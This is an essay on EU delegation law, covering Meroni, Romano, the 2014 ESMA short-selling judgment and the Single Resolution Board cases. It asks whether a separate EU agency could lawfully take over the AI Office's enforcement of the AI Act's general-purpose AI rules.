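# The 2014 EU short-selling ruling and whether an EU agency could enforce AI law

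## EU agencies, the AI Office and the older limits on delegation

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, splits enforcement between national authorities, which police most AI systems, and the European Commission, which alone polices general-purpose AI models. These are models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 that can perform many kinds of task. The Commission can demand information from their developers, require corrective measures and impose fines. Some people who want more independent enforcement would give the Commission's role to a separate EU agency. Whether that would be lawful depends on how much power the EU can give to a body that its founding Treaties did not set up.

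The leading modern authority on delegation to EU agencies is Case C-270/12, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (the short-selling ruling). On 22 January 2014, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the power of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict short selling, which is the sale of borrowed securities in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom had challenged that power by relying on two much older judgments, *Meroni* from 1958 and *Romano* from 1981, which most lawyers had for decades taken to set the outer limit of what an agency could do.

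### Institutions, departments and agencies

An EU institution is a body that the Treaties themselves create, such as the Commission, the Parliament or the Court of Justice. Institutions divide their staff into departments, which the Commission calls Directorates-General, and a department has no legal existence apart from its institution. An EU agency does. It has its own legal personality, and it owes its existence to ordinary EU legislation. No official definition exists, as Scholten and van Rijsbergen, in *The Limits of Agencification in the European Union*, point out, and even the EU's own documents disagree about how many agencies there are; the two scholars counted at least 35 in 2014. (They set aside the "executive agencies", which the Commission creates to manage spending programmes and can dissolve when it likes.)

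EU agencies differ in how much power they hold. In his 2010 article *EU agencies*, Chamon uses a four-step scale from the legal scholars Stefan Griller and Andreas Orator. Ordinary agencies gather information and advise. "Pre-decision-making" agencies, such as the European Medicines Agency and the European Food Safety Authority, prepare decisions that the Commission formally takes, which is also known as the endorsement model. Decision-making agencies bind companies directly, as when the EU trademark office grants or refuses a trademark or the aviation safety agency certifies aircraft parts. The highest step is a rule-making agency, with discretion to turn broad legislation into concrete rules, but Chamon found none in 2010. An AI agency that issued its own orders and fines would need to be at least a decision-making agency.

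### Where the AI Office sits

The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than a separate EU agency. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* of 24 January 2024 places it in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT) and subjects it to that department's annual management plan. Its officials come from the department's existing staff, and its operating money comes from Digital Europe, an EU spending programme. The Office investigates possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, but it only assists in preparing any resulting "decisions of the Commission". According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, it employs more than 125 people.

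Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that any reference to the Office means the Commission. Under Article 64, the Commission develops the EU's expertise in AI through the Office. Everyday descriptions therefore use the two names interchangeably. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, first states that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the general-purpose AI rules, and a few paragraphs later that the AI Office has "sole authority" over them. Both statements are correct because the two are legally the same body.

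Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) interpret the Office's status in the same way in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*. Unlike EU agencies, the Office lacks legal personality, and it issues no binding decisions of its own. They find that its autonomy is also limited by DG CNECT's plan, which steers its priorities and resources, and by the powers of neighbouring bodies. A medical AI system that handles patient data, for instance, would also concern the European Data Protection Board, and nobody has settled how the two would resolve a disagreement. They also worry that outsiders cannot see what the Office contributed to a given Commission decision, which makes the decision harder to contest.

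One remedy they consider potentially more effective is to turn the Office into an agency with its own legal identity and the authority to issue binding decisions, subject to appeal and judicial scrutiny. The risk they see is that the agency might drift from the Commission's strategy, lose touch with the rest of the EU administration, or limit its work to "pure AI". They do not work through the case law on delegation, and mention only that critics of agencies fear damage to the principles by which the EU delegates power. Their models, the food safety and medicines agencies, are a little awkward because Chamon's scale places both among the bodies that leave the final decision to the Commission.

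The idea of a separate body is older than the Office. In 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, the European Parliament wanted an independent AI Office with legal personality. Its two lead negotiators on the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had circulated a draft that replaced a planned advisory board with such an office, which would have its own funding and staff and answer to the Parliament and the Council. A Euractiv report republished by PYMNTS described the proposed office as little short of a new EU agency. It would mostly have supported and coordinated national authorities. The only binding power mentioned in the report was to decide, within three months, which authority should enforce the law when national authorities seriously disagreed. Euractiv reported opposition from conservative members over money. The final Act left the Office in the Commission.

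Because of that choice, the limits on delegation do not constrain the AI Office as it now stands. They apply when one body holds a power and another comes to exercise it. When AI Office staff investigate a developer and the Commission then adopts the decision, the Commission is still exercising its own power and has to defend the decision in court.

However, being inside an institution does not by itself exempt a body from *Meroni*. Chamon points to *Tralli*, a 2005 case in which the Court applied *Meroni* to a delegation wholly within the European Central Bank, from its Governing Council to its Executive Board. The AI Office differs because the 2024 Decision gives it no power to adopt binding acts, whereas the Executive Board had received a power to adopt rules on staff employment. If the Commission let the Office issue fines in its own name, *Tralli* would become relevant.

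### *Meroni*: scrap metal and the limits of discretion

*Meroni* began as a dispute over an unpaid bill. In the 1950s the steelmakers of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, were short of scrap iron and had to import it at higher prices than those inside the Community. The High Authority, the Community's executive and the predecessor of the Commission, wanted to stop the internal price from rising to the import price. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, reconstructs the High Authority's solution from the court file. Firms that used scrap had to join an equalisation scheme and pay a contribution for each tonne they bought. The rate was uniform and depended on the gap between average import and internal prices. The proceeds reimbursed importers for the extra they had paid.

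The High Authority left the running of this scheme to two companies under Belgian private law, the Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalization Fund, known in the case as "the Brussels agencies". They fixed the contribution rate and demanded payment. When a firm did not pay, the High Authority issued a decision that made the debt enforceable.

On 24 October 1956 the High Authority ordered two Italian sister companies, both called Meroni, to pay their unpaid contributions. They asked the Court to annul the orders, complaining that nobody had explained how the sum was calculated and that the scheme discriminated against them. Patrin (2021) recounts in *Meroni Behind the Scenes* that the companies told the Court that big steel firms dominated the bodies running the scheme, so that smaller firms were in effect being billed by their competitors. Patrin allows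 that they may have exaggerated the economic harm. The High Authority replied that it had not given full reasons because it had delegated the task and acted through the Brussels agencies. This defence made delegation the main issue in a case that had begun as a dispute over the sum owed.

The Court of Justice decided *Meroni v High Authority* on 13 June 1958, annulling the orders for more than one reason. The passage that made the case famous appears as the last point under the complaint of misuse of powers.

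The Court first found that the orders lacked adequate reasons, without which no court could review them. It then compared the Brussels agencies with the High Authority. Had the High Authority set the rate itself, the Treaty would have required it to state reasons and publish data, and firms could have challenged the result. The High Authority had imposed none of these conditions on the agencies when it delegated the power. The agencies therefore had more freedom than the High Authority itself, which could not delegate broader powers than it held.

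Karl Roemer, the Advocate General (the Court's independent adviser on the case), was concerned with judicial protection, and on Patrin's reading he would arguably have accepted a delegation that preserved it. The Court went further, on a point that neither side had raised. The Treaty listed several economic objectives that could conflict, and reconciling them required policy judgement. It also distributed powers among the Community's institutions, and the Court treated this "balance of powers" as a guarantee for the firms subject to those powers. The guarantee would be ineffective if an outside body made the policy choices.

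Lawyers still cite the case for the limit it set on delegation. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because the outcome should be much the same whoever exercises them. It may not delegate a power with "a wide margin of discretion" that lets the holder carry out "actual economic policy", because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the institution. The Court called this "an actual transfer of responsibility" and held that the Brussels agencies' powers were of this kind.

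The Meroni doctrine, as later courts and scholars use the term, bundles several conditions, and an arrangement can fail on any one of them:

1. The delegating body can pass on only powers that it holds itself, and the same duties must travel with them, including the duties to give reasons and to publish.
2. It must make the transfer by an express decision. Nobody may presume one.
3. The powers must be executive and clearly defined, with no wide discretion over policy.
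4. The delegating body must supervise how the delegate uses them.
5. A court must be able to review their exercise strictly, against objective criteria that the delegating body has laid down.

Scholten and van Rijsbergen add that, under the same judgment, a body may delegate only if doing so is necessary for the tasks the Treaty gives it.

It is unclear how well any of this fits a modern EU agency, and Chamon doubted in 2010 that it fits well. The Brussels agencies in *Meroni* were private companies outside the Community's structure, while today's agencies are public bodies with a statute. Chamon also thought that scholars had misread the passage on the balance of powers, which in 1958 served to protect firms rather than to maintain boundaries between institutions. Other writers argued that most agencies took over work from national authorities, so no EU institution had delegated anything.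 That argument would be of little use to an AI agency, because the AI Act gave enforcement against general-purpose models to the Commission from the start. A new agency would be taking over an EU institution's powers, which would bring it closer to the facts of *Meroni* than most agencies are.

Chamon also notes that the Commission has favoured a strict reading of *Meroni* because that reading restrains bodies that might become its rivals. The Commission is also the institution that must propose any new agency.

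The Court never dropped the test. In *Alliance for Natural Health* (2005), it again required a clearly defined power and strict review against objective criteria, this time for powers that the EU legislature had delegated to the Commission.

### *Romano*: no acts with the force of law

*Romano* concerned a pension. Mr Romano had rights to one in Belgium and another in Italy, and the Belgian institution reduced what it paid him. It relied partly on a method of calculation from the Administrative Commission, a body that the Council had set up by regulation to handle questions of administration and interpretation about social security for people who moved between member states. (It had nothing to do with the European Commission beyond assisting it.)

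The Court held that the method could guide national authorities but could not bind them. The Council had no right to empower a body like the Administrative Commission to adopt acts "having the force of law". Scholten and van Rijsbergen trace the reasoning to two features of the Treaty of the time. It did not list such bodies among those that could adopt binding decisions, and it provided for judicial review only of acts of the Council and the Commission.

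Scholars have never agreed on how far *Meroni* limits the powers of EU agencies. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, describes the case at one point as barring agencies from regulatory powers and at another as confining them to non-binding decisions. Under the first reading, an agency could not write rules for a whole industry but could still issue an order to one company, while the second would rule out the order as well. As early as 1994, while the question was still open, the EU's legislature created two agencies, the trademark office and a plant variety office, with the power to bind individual applicants.

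Under *Meroni*, an agency could not exercise wide discretion, and under *Romano*, at least on the broad reading, it could not make binding decisions. A strong regulator seemed to need both powers, because it has to judge whether a company's conduct is acceptable and then make the company change it.

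## What the Court decided about ESMA in 2014

Article 28 of the EU's short-selling regulation gave ESMA some power to judge whether a financial market is in danger and then to issue orders that bind traders directly. The regulation dates from March 2012, and by May the United Kingdom had asked the Court of Justice to annul the article.

A short seller profits when the price falls. Suppose a trader borrows 100 shares and sells them at €50 each, for €5,000 in total. If the price drops to €40, the trader buys 100 shares for €4,000, returns them to the lender and keeps €1,000, minus the borrowing fee. If the price rises to €60, the trader loses €1,000 and still owes the fee. Short sellers can help correct prices that are too high in ordinary times, but in a panic their sales add to everyone else's. After the financial crisis, the EU's legislature wanted someone to have the power to stop them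 before prices fell out of control.

### What Article 28 allows

Article 28 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 236/2012* (2012) lets ESMA issue two kinds of order. ESMA can require people with net short positions (their bets on a fall, minus what they own of the same security) to report them to a national authority or disclose them to the public. It can also prohibit or set conditions on short sales and similar transactions. An order may cover one security or a whole class, and ESMA may make exceptions, for instance for market makers, the firms that keep trading going by standing ready to buy and sell.

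ESMA can act only if two conditions hold. First, there must be a cross-border threat to the integrity and orderly working of financial markets, or to the stability of all or part of the EU's financial system. Second, national authorities must not have adequately addressed that threat. Under Article 30, the Commission can adopt further rules on what counts as such a threat.

National authorities therefore act first. When an authority plans certain emergency measures, ESMA has 24 hours to give an opinion on whether they are necessary and proportionate, and it can add that authorities elsewhere should act too. An authority that does not follow the opinion must publish its reasons within another 24 hours. ESMA must then consider whether to use Article 28 itself.

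If ESMA makes such an order, it must consider how far the order would significantly reduce the threat or help national authorities monitor it. It must also consider whether the order would encourage regulatory arbitrage, the shifting of business to wherever the rules are looser, and whether it would harm the efficiency of markets out of proportion to its benefits, for example by leaving too few buyers and sellers.

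The procedure is fairly demanding for an emergency power. ESMA consults the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. It notifies the national authorities concerned, normally at least 24 hours ahead, and gives them its evidence. It then publishes the order and the reasons for it. The order expires after three months unless ESMA renews it. Each renewal has to meet the same conditions, but the article doesn't limit the number of renewals. An ESMA order prevails over any earlier emergency measure by a national authority, which later became important in the dispute about the article's legal basis.

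### First plea: too much discretion

Schammo (2014), in *Protecting the City of London*, counts the case among four that the United Kingdom brought against EU financial measures because it saw them all as threats to London's position as a financial centre. The others concerned a financial transaction tax, a cap on bankers' bonuses and the European Central Bank's policy on where large clearing houses should be located.

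The United Kingdom's first plea was that Article 28 failed the *Meroni* test because it gave ESMA "a very large measure of discretion" of a political kind. The plea had some merit. No instrument can measure a threat to financial stability, and a ban on short selling helps some investors at the expense of others. An official who decides whether the threat justifies harming those investors is arguably making economic policy.

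The Court disagreed. It noted in paragraph 43 that ESMA, unlike the Belgian companies in *Meroni*, was created by the EU legislature. It could have confined *Meroni* to private bodies on that ground, but it applied the test anyway. Schammo infers that the Court was not ready to abandon *Meroni*, although it would not read the case's requirements narrowly or readily find that a delegation broke them.

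In paragraphs 46 to 53, the Court found that Article 28 did not take ESMA beyond the limits of its founding regulation, which already foresaw powers of this type, and that the conditions attached to the power restricted how ESMA could use it. According to the press release that accompanied the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the Court went through nearly all of these conditions: the cross-border threat, the failure of national authorities, the factors to weigh, the duties to consult and notify, and the review every three months, which meant that any measure could only be temporary. The Court also treated the Commission's right to specify what amounts to a threat as evidence that the legislature had closely defined the power.

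The Court concluded in paragraph 53 that the powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review" in the light of the legislature's objectives, and so complied with *Meroni*.

The Court's description of ESMA's powers as "precisely" delineated is generous. Several of the conditions in Article 28 are procedural, and requiring ESMA to consider a factor does not determine how much weight to give it. Two competent regulators could therefore follow the article on the same facts and reach opposite decisions. The Court accepted discretion within criteria and conditions that a court can check. Scholars disagree about whether this changed the *Meroni* doctrine or only applied it to a public agency.

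### Second plea: general rules with the force of law

An ESMA ban can apply to everyone who might want to short a given share. Lawyers call such a ban a measure of general application, as opposed to a decision addressed to a named person. The United Kingdom argued that *Romano* had forbidden this kind of act, one "having the force of law".

In paragraph 64 the Court accepted that Article 28 allowed ESMA to adopt measures of general application. In paragraph 65 it found no conflict with *Romano* (1981), because the Treaties had changed since then. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) has allowed people to challenge acts of the EU's "bodies, offices or agencies" in court. Article 277 lets a party to a case argue that a general act of such a body is unlawful and should not apply. The Court inferred that the Treaty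 "expressly permits" agencies to adopt acts of general application (quoted in Repasi, 2014, *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*).

That wording is stronger than the two articles support. They deal with how to challenge an agency's act and do not cover who may give the agency its power. The Court was more careful later in the same judgment. In paragraph 79 it acknowledged that the Treaties contain no provision for conferring powers on an agency, and said only that several provisions "presuppose" the possibility. This is the better argument, because the Treaty would hardly provide for judicial review of binding agency acts if no such acts could lawfully exist.

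The change in the Treaties also removed much of *Romano*'s original purpose. One worry in 1981 was that nobody could challenge the body's acts before the Court. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) notes that this worry has lost its force because anyone with standing can now bring a challenge. It also interprets paragraphs 63 to 67 as reducing the second plea to the first. The legislature had given ESMA clearly defined executive powers and nothing close to a power to legislate, so *Romano* posed no separate obstacle.

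For an agency that wants to bind companies, the *Romano* part of the ruling was probably more valuable than the *Meroni* part. *Meroni* had always allowed agencies some executive powers, but the broad reading of *Romano* would have ruled out binding acts however tightly the legislature defined them.

### Third plea: powers reserved for the Commission

The third argument relied on newer Treaty articles. Article 290 TFEU lets the legislature delegate to the Commission the power to supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. Article 291 gives the Commission or, in special cases, the Council the power to implement a law that needs uniform conditions for implementation across the EU. Neither article mentions agencies. The United Kingdom argued that these articles covered every permitted way to confer such powers, so the legislature could not give an agency the power to adopt general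 measures.

If the Court had agreed, Article 28 would have been invalid however carefully it was drafted. An agency might have kept the power to decide individual cases, but only the Commission or the Council could have issued general orders.

The Court answered that Articles 290 and 291 do not cover every power an EU body can be given. It first reasoned, in paragraph 79, that Articles 263, 265, 267 and 277 all subject agencies to judicial control, which implies that agencies hold powers those two articles do not mention. It then found, in paragraphs 82 and 83, that ESMA's power differed from the situations covered by Articles 290 and 291, because Article 28 required ESMA to take decisions in a field that called for "specific technical and professional expertise".

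Finally, in paragraphs 85 and 86, the Court read Article 28 as part of a set of rules that equipped national authorities and ESMA to deal with threats to financial stability. It said that these bodies needed to be able to restrict short selling temporarily, were highly expert and worked closely together. It concluded that the article, read in that context, did not undermine the Treaty's rules on delegation.

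Expertise explains why the legislature might prefer an agency, but the Commission also adopts highly technical rules under Articles 290 and 291, and the legislature gave it the power to define the threats in Article 28. The Court did not set out a general test for when a power has to go to the Commission and when an agency may have it.

### Fourth plea: Article 114 and the Advocate General

The United Kingdom came closest to winning on the regulation's legal basis, which had little to do with *Meroni*. Every EU law needs a legal basis, a Treaty article that authorises it. The short-selling regulation rested on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. The AI Act relies on the same article for most of its rules, so the scope of Article 114 also matters for an AI agency.

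The United Kingdom argued that the article allows the legislature to adopt general measures but not individual decisions. ESMA, however, could address its orders to particular firms.

Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised the Court to annul Article 28, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013) reported on 12 September 2013. ESMA would step in when national authorities had failed to agree on a course of action, and its decision would override theirs. In his view, this did not bring national laws closer together. He concluded in paragraph 52 of the opinion that it replaced national decisions with EU-level ones, which Article 114 did not authorise.

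Jääskinen thought the EU clearly needed some power to act, because one country's failure to deal with short selling could distort the banking systems of others. But he proposed basing that power on Article 352 TFEU instead of Article 114. Article 352 applies when the EU needs to act to reach a Treaty objective and no other article gives it the power. It requires all member states in the Council to agree, whereas Article 114 requires only a qualified majority. The Commission must also alert national parliaments to any proposal based on Article 352. Jääskinen regarded this procedure as more democratic.

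It would also have given the United Kingdom a veto over any replacement for Article 28. *Advocate General Supports UK Short Selling Challenge* (2013), a notice from Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers argued the British case, pointed out that a replacement would need unanimity.

Jääskinen advised the Court to reject the United Kingdom's remaining pleas if it accepted Article 114 as the legal basis, because he thought ESMA's powers respected the constitutional rules on delegation. The Advocate General and the Court therefore agreed that an agency could hold the power, but disagreed about which Treaty article could support it.

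The Court upheld Article 114 as the legal basis after checking two requirements. The first was that the regulation contained "measures for the approximation" of national rules, the Treaty's phrase for harmonisation. The legislature has discretion over the method, especially in fields with complex technical features (paragraph 102), and the Court accepted that the method may include setting up an expert body to help carry out the harmonised rules. Article 114 does not limit the addressees of the resulting measures to member states. In some fields general rules may not be enough to keep the market unified, so the Court allowed measures on a specific product or class of products and, "if necessary, individual measures concerning those products" (paragraph 106). Article 28 fitted this description because it let ESMA address particular market participants as a last resort and in very specific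 circumstances.

The second requirement was that the regulation aim to improve the internal market. The Court found that common rules on short selling prevent the obstacles that arise when each country reacts in its own way (paragraphs 113 and 114). It added that ESMA's task was to respond to market behaviour with cross-border effects, which national authorities could not handle alone (paragraph 115).

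This reasoning fully answers the British argument about individual decisions, but only part of Jääskinen's objection. The Court explained why the EU would want a single decision in a crisis and why an agency might be a sensible way to get one, but Jääskinen had conceded most of that. He objected that overruling a national regulator is a strange way to harmonise national law, and the Court in effect replied that the legislature may choose its method. If that is right, it is hard to see which centralised enforcement power would fall outside Article 114, as long as the legislature could point to differing national practice and a cross-border market. The Court's references to a last resort and very specific circumstances may limit this, or they may only describe the facts of the case.

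Several commentators found the reasoning thin. *The European Court of Justice selling us short* calls the decision disappointing, "not least for its brevity" and its failure to engage fully with the Advocate General's arguments. Schammo notes that the Court readily adopted the legislature's own justifications from the regulation's preamble. The outcome did not surprise him, because earlier case law had read Article 114 broadly and Jääskinen's view would have had "dire" consequences for the EU's whole system of financial supervision. The barrister Paul Stanley wrote in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* that the judgment gave "unequivocal support" to an expansive view of what the EU may do.

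### The power in use: March 2020

On 16 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through Europe, ESMA (2020) used Article 28 to halve the threshold at which traders had to report net short positions to national authorities. The threshold fell from 0.2% to 0.1% of a company's issued share capital. For a company with share capital worth €1 billion, that meant reporting positions of €1 million or more, down from €2 million.

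The order was based on Article 28(1)(a), the milder of the two powers, and did not limit how much traders could short. It covered shares on the EU's regulated markets but exempted market makers, certain operations to stabilise a share's price, and companies whose shares traded mainly outside the EU. It took effect on publication and was to last three months.

The decision addresses each condition in Article 28 in turn. As evidence of a threat, ESMA cited a fall of about 30% in EU stock markets since 20 February. The threat affected the whole EU, so the cross-border condition was met. To show that national authorities had failed to address the threat, ESMA recorded that Spain had banned short sales of 69 shares and Italy of 85, but that each ban had lasted only one trading day. No national authority had lowered the reporting threshold. ESMA consulted the ESRB, which raised no objection, and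 notified the national authorities.

ESMA still had to exercise considerable judgement, as one passage illustrates. It considered that markets had functioned in an orderly way and largely kept their integrity despite the extraordinary losses, but it found a serious threat to both because further selling could make things worse. Although this is consistent with Article 28, which requires a threat and not actual damage, a court reviewing the decision would have had to assess a forecast.

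ESMA renewed the order in June and again in September. The second renewal was *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2020/1689* (2020). By then, the Euro Stoxx 50 index of large companies had recovered to 14% below its February level, but ESMA still saw a serious threat, citing the fragile economy and bank shares, which had fallen further since June. It also had evidence that the extra reports were useful. Positions between 0.1% and 0.2%, which regulators would not otherwise have seen, made up about 13% of all net short positions on average, and in some countries up to roughly half of those reported.

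The renewal also exposed a weakness in one of the conditions the Court had relied on in 2014, that ESMA may act only where national authorities have not dealt with the threat adequately. In September ESMA found that none of them had lowered the reporting threshold, "as they can rely on" its own order from June. ESMA's order had thus partly caused the inaction that helped to justify renewing it. ESMA renewed the order once more in December 2020 and later let it expire. In September 2021 the Commission adopted a change to the ordinary notification threshold in Regulation 236/2012 that did not depend on an emergency.

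## How much discretion an agency may have after the ruling

The Court let ESMA judge whether markets were in danger because Article 28 set conditions on that judgement. The Court did not say how many conditions an agency needs, or when judgement becomes policymaking. It returned to both questions a decade later, in cases about two failed banks, one Spanish and one Latvian.

### Policy choices, limited choices and technical questions

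A body has wide discretion when it can choose between conflicting policy objectives. Bounded discretion also leaves room for judgement, but legislation limits it with criteria and conditions that a court can check. A technical assessment applies expertise to a question of fact or a forecast, such as whether a bank will run out of cash this week. Experts may give different answers, but they disagree about what is likely, not about what is desirable.

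The distinction between bounded discretion and technical assessment matters, even though agencies are barred only from exercising wide discretion, because one EU court used it to try to justify a whole agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB). The SRB deals with failing banks. "Resolution" is a procedure for selling, restructuring or breaking up such a bank without ordinary insolvency.

*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), explains that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) may resolve a bank only if the bank is failing or likely to fail, nothing else would prevent the failure in time, and resolution is in the public interest. Resolution is in the public interest if it is necessary and proportionate to achieve at least one of five objectives, and ordinary insolvency would not achieve them to the same extent.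 The objectives are to keep critical functions running, avoid serious harm to financial stability, protect public funds, protect insured depositors and investors, and protect clients' money and assets. They rank equally, and the SRB must balance them case by case.

Suppose a failing bank processes card payments for a fifth of a country's shops. The SRB's analysts estimate that in an ordinary insolvency the shops would lose the service for five days. To make this seemingly technical estimate, the analysts had to decide whether card payments were a critical function and how pessimistic to be about rival banks stepping in. The SRB must then decide whether five days of disruption justify wiping out the shareholders. Its discretion is bounded, and its analysts have already exercised much of it in making the estimate.

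### Relaxed, replaced or preserved?

Scholars have read the short-selling ruling in at least three ways. The writers below all discuss the ruling or the wider doctrine with financial regulation in mind, not AI.

On one reading, the Court relaxed *Meroni*. Pelkmans and Simoncini (2014) called the judgment another sign of a slow process of "mellowing Meroni", a process they thought the single market needed. Simoncini (2021) described it as a "partial revision" of the doctrine's boundaries. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) found that the Court had made *Meroni* more flexible and had superseded *Romano*. According to European Law Blog, the judgment mainly confirmed that much of what the EU already did with expert agencies was legal.

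In Simoncini's view, the *Meroni* doctrine had weakened in practice well before the Court loosened it. She describes how ESMA and its sister authorities for banking and insurance draft technical standards that the Commission then adopts, under a procedure that leaves it little room to depart from the draft. The authorities also issue guidelines. These aren't binding, but those who don't follow them may have to explain why, and the authorities can publish their names.

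The subtitle of Scholten and van Rijsbergen's 2014 article *The ESMA-Short Selling Case* describes the Court as erecting a new delegation doctrine on the "Meroni-Romano remnants". They pointed out that the Court had never before applied *Meroni*'s ban on discretionary powers directly to an agency. Their reading has some support, because the 2014 Court passed over several of the 1958 conditions and concentrated on whether the agency's powers were precisely defined and subject to judicial review.

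The most cautious reading is that *Meroni* still applies and that the Court upheld ESMA's power because the legislature had drawn Article 28 so tightly. Schammo's view that the Court was not ready to abandon the *Meroni* test supports this reading. So does Merijn Chamon's later criticism of the General Court, reported by Simoncini, in which he measures a modern agency against the facts of the 1958 case. Griller's position is close to this. In slides for the European Banking Authority, he argued that the older cases are meant to ensure that an agency's powers are sufficiently defined, limited and controlled. His test was whether the agency uses wide discretion, including over economic choices, in acts that bind outsiders.

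The "relaxed" and "preserved" readings lead to the same result for ESMA but would lead to different results for an agency with looser instructions. If the Court relaxed the doctrine, it might also uphold a statute with fewer conditions than Article 28. If it upheld ESMA's powers only because of Article 28's conditions, a legislature that leaves them out runs a serious risk of having its statute struck down.

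### Delegation and conferral

An older objection would make all three readings irrelevant. The objection is that limits designed for delegation do not fit conferral, in which the legislature grants a power directly. In *Meroni*, the High Authority delegated one of its own powers, whereas ESMA received its power directly from the EU legislature.

Some of the conditions in the 1958 *Meroni* judgment fit EU agencies poorly. For instance, no one held the power to ban short sales across the EU before the Parliament and the Council created it and gave it to ESMA, so no previous holder's powers could limit ESMA's. *Meroni* also expected a delegating body to supervise the use of the powers it delegated, but the Parliament and the Council are not equipped to supervise an agency's daily decisions.

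The objection is weaker against the ban on wide discretion, because an agency that makes policy takes choices away from the Treaty institutions no matter who gave it the power. The Grand Chamber, the large panel of judges that hears the Court's most important cases, reasoned similarly in *Commission v SRB*, decided on 18 June 2024. According to the CJEU's digest of the case, the Court held that delegating a broad discretionary power would undermine the balance of powers by giving it to bodies other than those the Treaties had established for the purpose. The Court applied this to the SRB, which also gets its powers from a regulation.

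The Grand Chamber added that these limits depend only on whether an agency has broad discretion or precisely defined executive powers, not on whether it adopts individual or general acts. An AI agency would therefore gain little by arguing that its powers came from the legislature rather than the Commission.

### Banco Popular: who made the decision?

On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB) concluded that Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, would probably soon be unable to pay its debts. Depositors had been withdrawing their money, and the bank's board told the ECB the same day that the bank was likely to fail. On 7 June the SRB adopted a resolution scheme that wrote down and converted the bank's capital instruments and transferred the resulting shares to Banco Santander for €1. The Commission endorsed the scheme less than an hour later, as Simoncini recounts.

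Investors who had lost their money filed about 100 actions, and the General Court selected five as test cases. The investors argued, among other things, that the SRB had made the real decision and the Commission had simply approved it. If that was true, an agency had chosen between financial stability and the interests of shareholders and creditors, and such a choice is hard to distinguish from policy.

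The regulation that set up the SRB is meant to prevent this. Once the SRB adopts a scheme, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its "discretionary aspects". Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also propose that the Council object because resolution is not in the public interest, or that the Council approve or reject a material change in the amount drawn from the Single Resolution Fund. If the Commission or the Council objects to a discretionary aspect, the SRB has eight hours to change the scheme in line with their reasons. If the Council finds no public interest in resolution, the bank is wound up in an orderly way under national law.

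On 1 June 2022 the General Court dismissed all five actions. According to the CJEU's digest, it held that the SRB had no autonomous power, because a scheme took effect only when an institution had endorsed its discretionary aspects. This left the Commission or the Council with legal and political responsibility for resolution policy. In Simoncini's analysis, the General Court assigned technical powers to the SRB and discretion to the Commission.

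The General Court also found that the Commission had examined the scheme properly. The Commission's representative had sat in on SRB meetings and seen early drafts, so the Commission could agree with the SRB's reasons without writing its own.

Simoncini reports two objections to this. Chamon pointed out that the High Authority also had an observer with a veto on the boards of the Brussels agencies, but this did not save the scrap scheme in 1958. Filipe Brito Bastos objected to the borrowed reasons because, if the Commission only writes that it agrees, nobody can tell whether it exercised its discretion or merely approved someone else's decision.

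The General Court's position also had an internal problem. It held that investors could challenge the SRB's scheme without challenging the Commission's endorsement, which is odd if the Commission made every choice that mattered.

### The Grand Chamber rejects the split

The Commission appealed, even though the investors had lost, because it disputed that they could sue over the scheme at all. The Grand Chamber agreed with the Commission. Three paragraphs of its judgment, which Simoncini picks out, are important for agencies in general:

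- **Paragraph 72** describes the broad discretion that an agency may not have. It concerns "the fundamental issues of the policy area", where someone must reconcile objectives that sometimes conflict.
- **Paragraph 77** accepts that objective criteria and conditions limit the SRB's discretion.
- **Paragraph 87** rejects the General Court's split. The discretionary aspects of a scheme are "inextricably linked" to the technical ones, so a court cannot use the distinction to decide which act investors should challenge.

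The Court gave several reasons why a scheme binds nobody until the Commission endorses it. Under the regulation, a scheme enters into force only if it is endorsed, and the SRB cannot adopt an act with independent legal effects. The endorsement also settles the scheme's content, because the Commission and the Council can replace the SRB's view of the discretionary aspects with their own. The Commission must therefore defend the result in court. Investors can sue over the endorsement and argue in that case that the scheme was unlawful. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), given in May on an appeal by Sberbank of Russia, again treated an SRB scheme as a preparatory act that nobody could challenge directly.

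The Commission's power to replace the SRB's view is also the best available answer to Chamon. The Grand Chamber recalled that in *Meroni* a bare power to refuse approval had not been enough to avoid a transfer of responsibility. The Commission can do more than refuse, since its objections oblige the SRB to rewrite the scheme. It is less clear that the Commission can do this in practice, within a day and usually during a banking crisis. It changed nothing in the Banco Popular scheme. The Court looked at the powers the regulation gives the Commission and did not ask for proof that the Commission had reached its own view. It responded similarly to the worry that the Commission merely borrows the SRB's reasons, saying that by endorsing a scheme the Commission adopts those reasons and has to answer for them.

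Paragraph 87 concerns only which act to challenge when the Commission has endorsed the whole scheme. The regulation still uses the term "discretionary aspects", and so did the Court when it explained why the Commission's role satisfied *Meroni*. The Court rejected the idea that these aspects can be separated from a finished scheme, but it relied on them to explain what the Commission is meant to decide.

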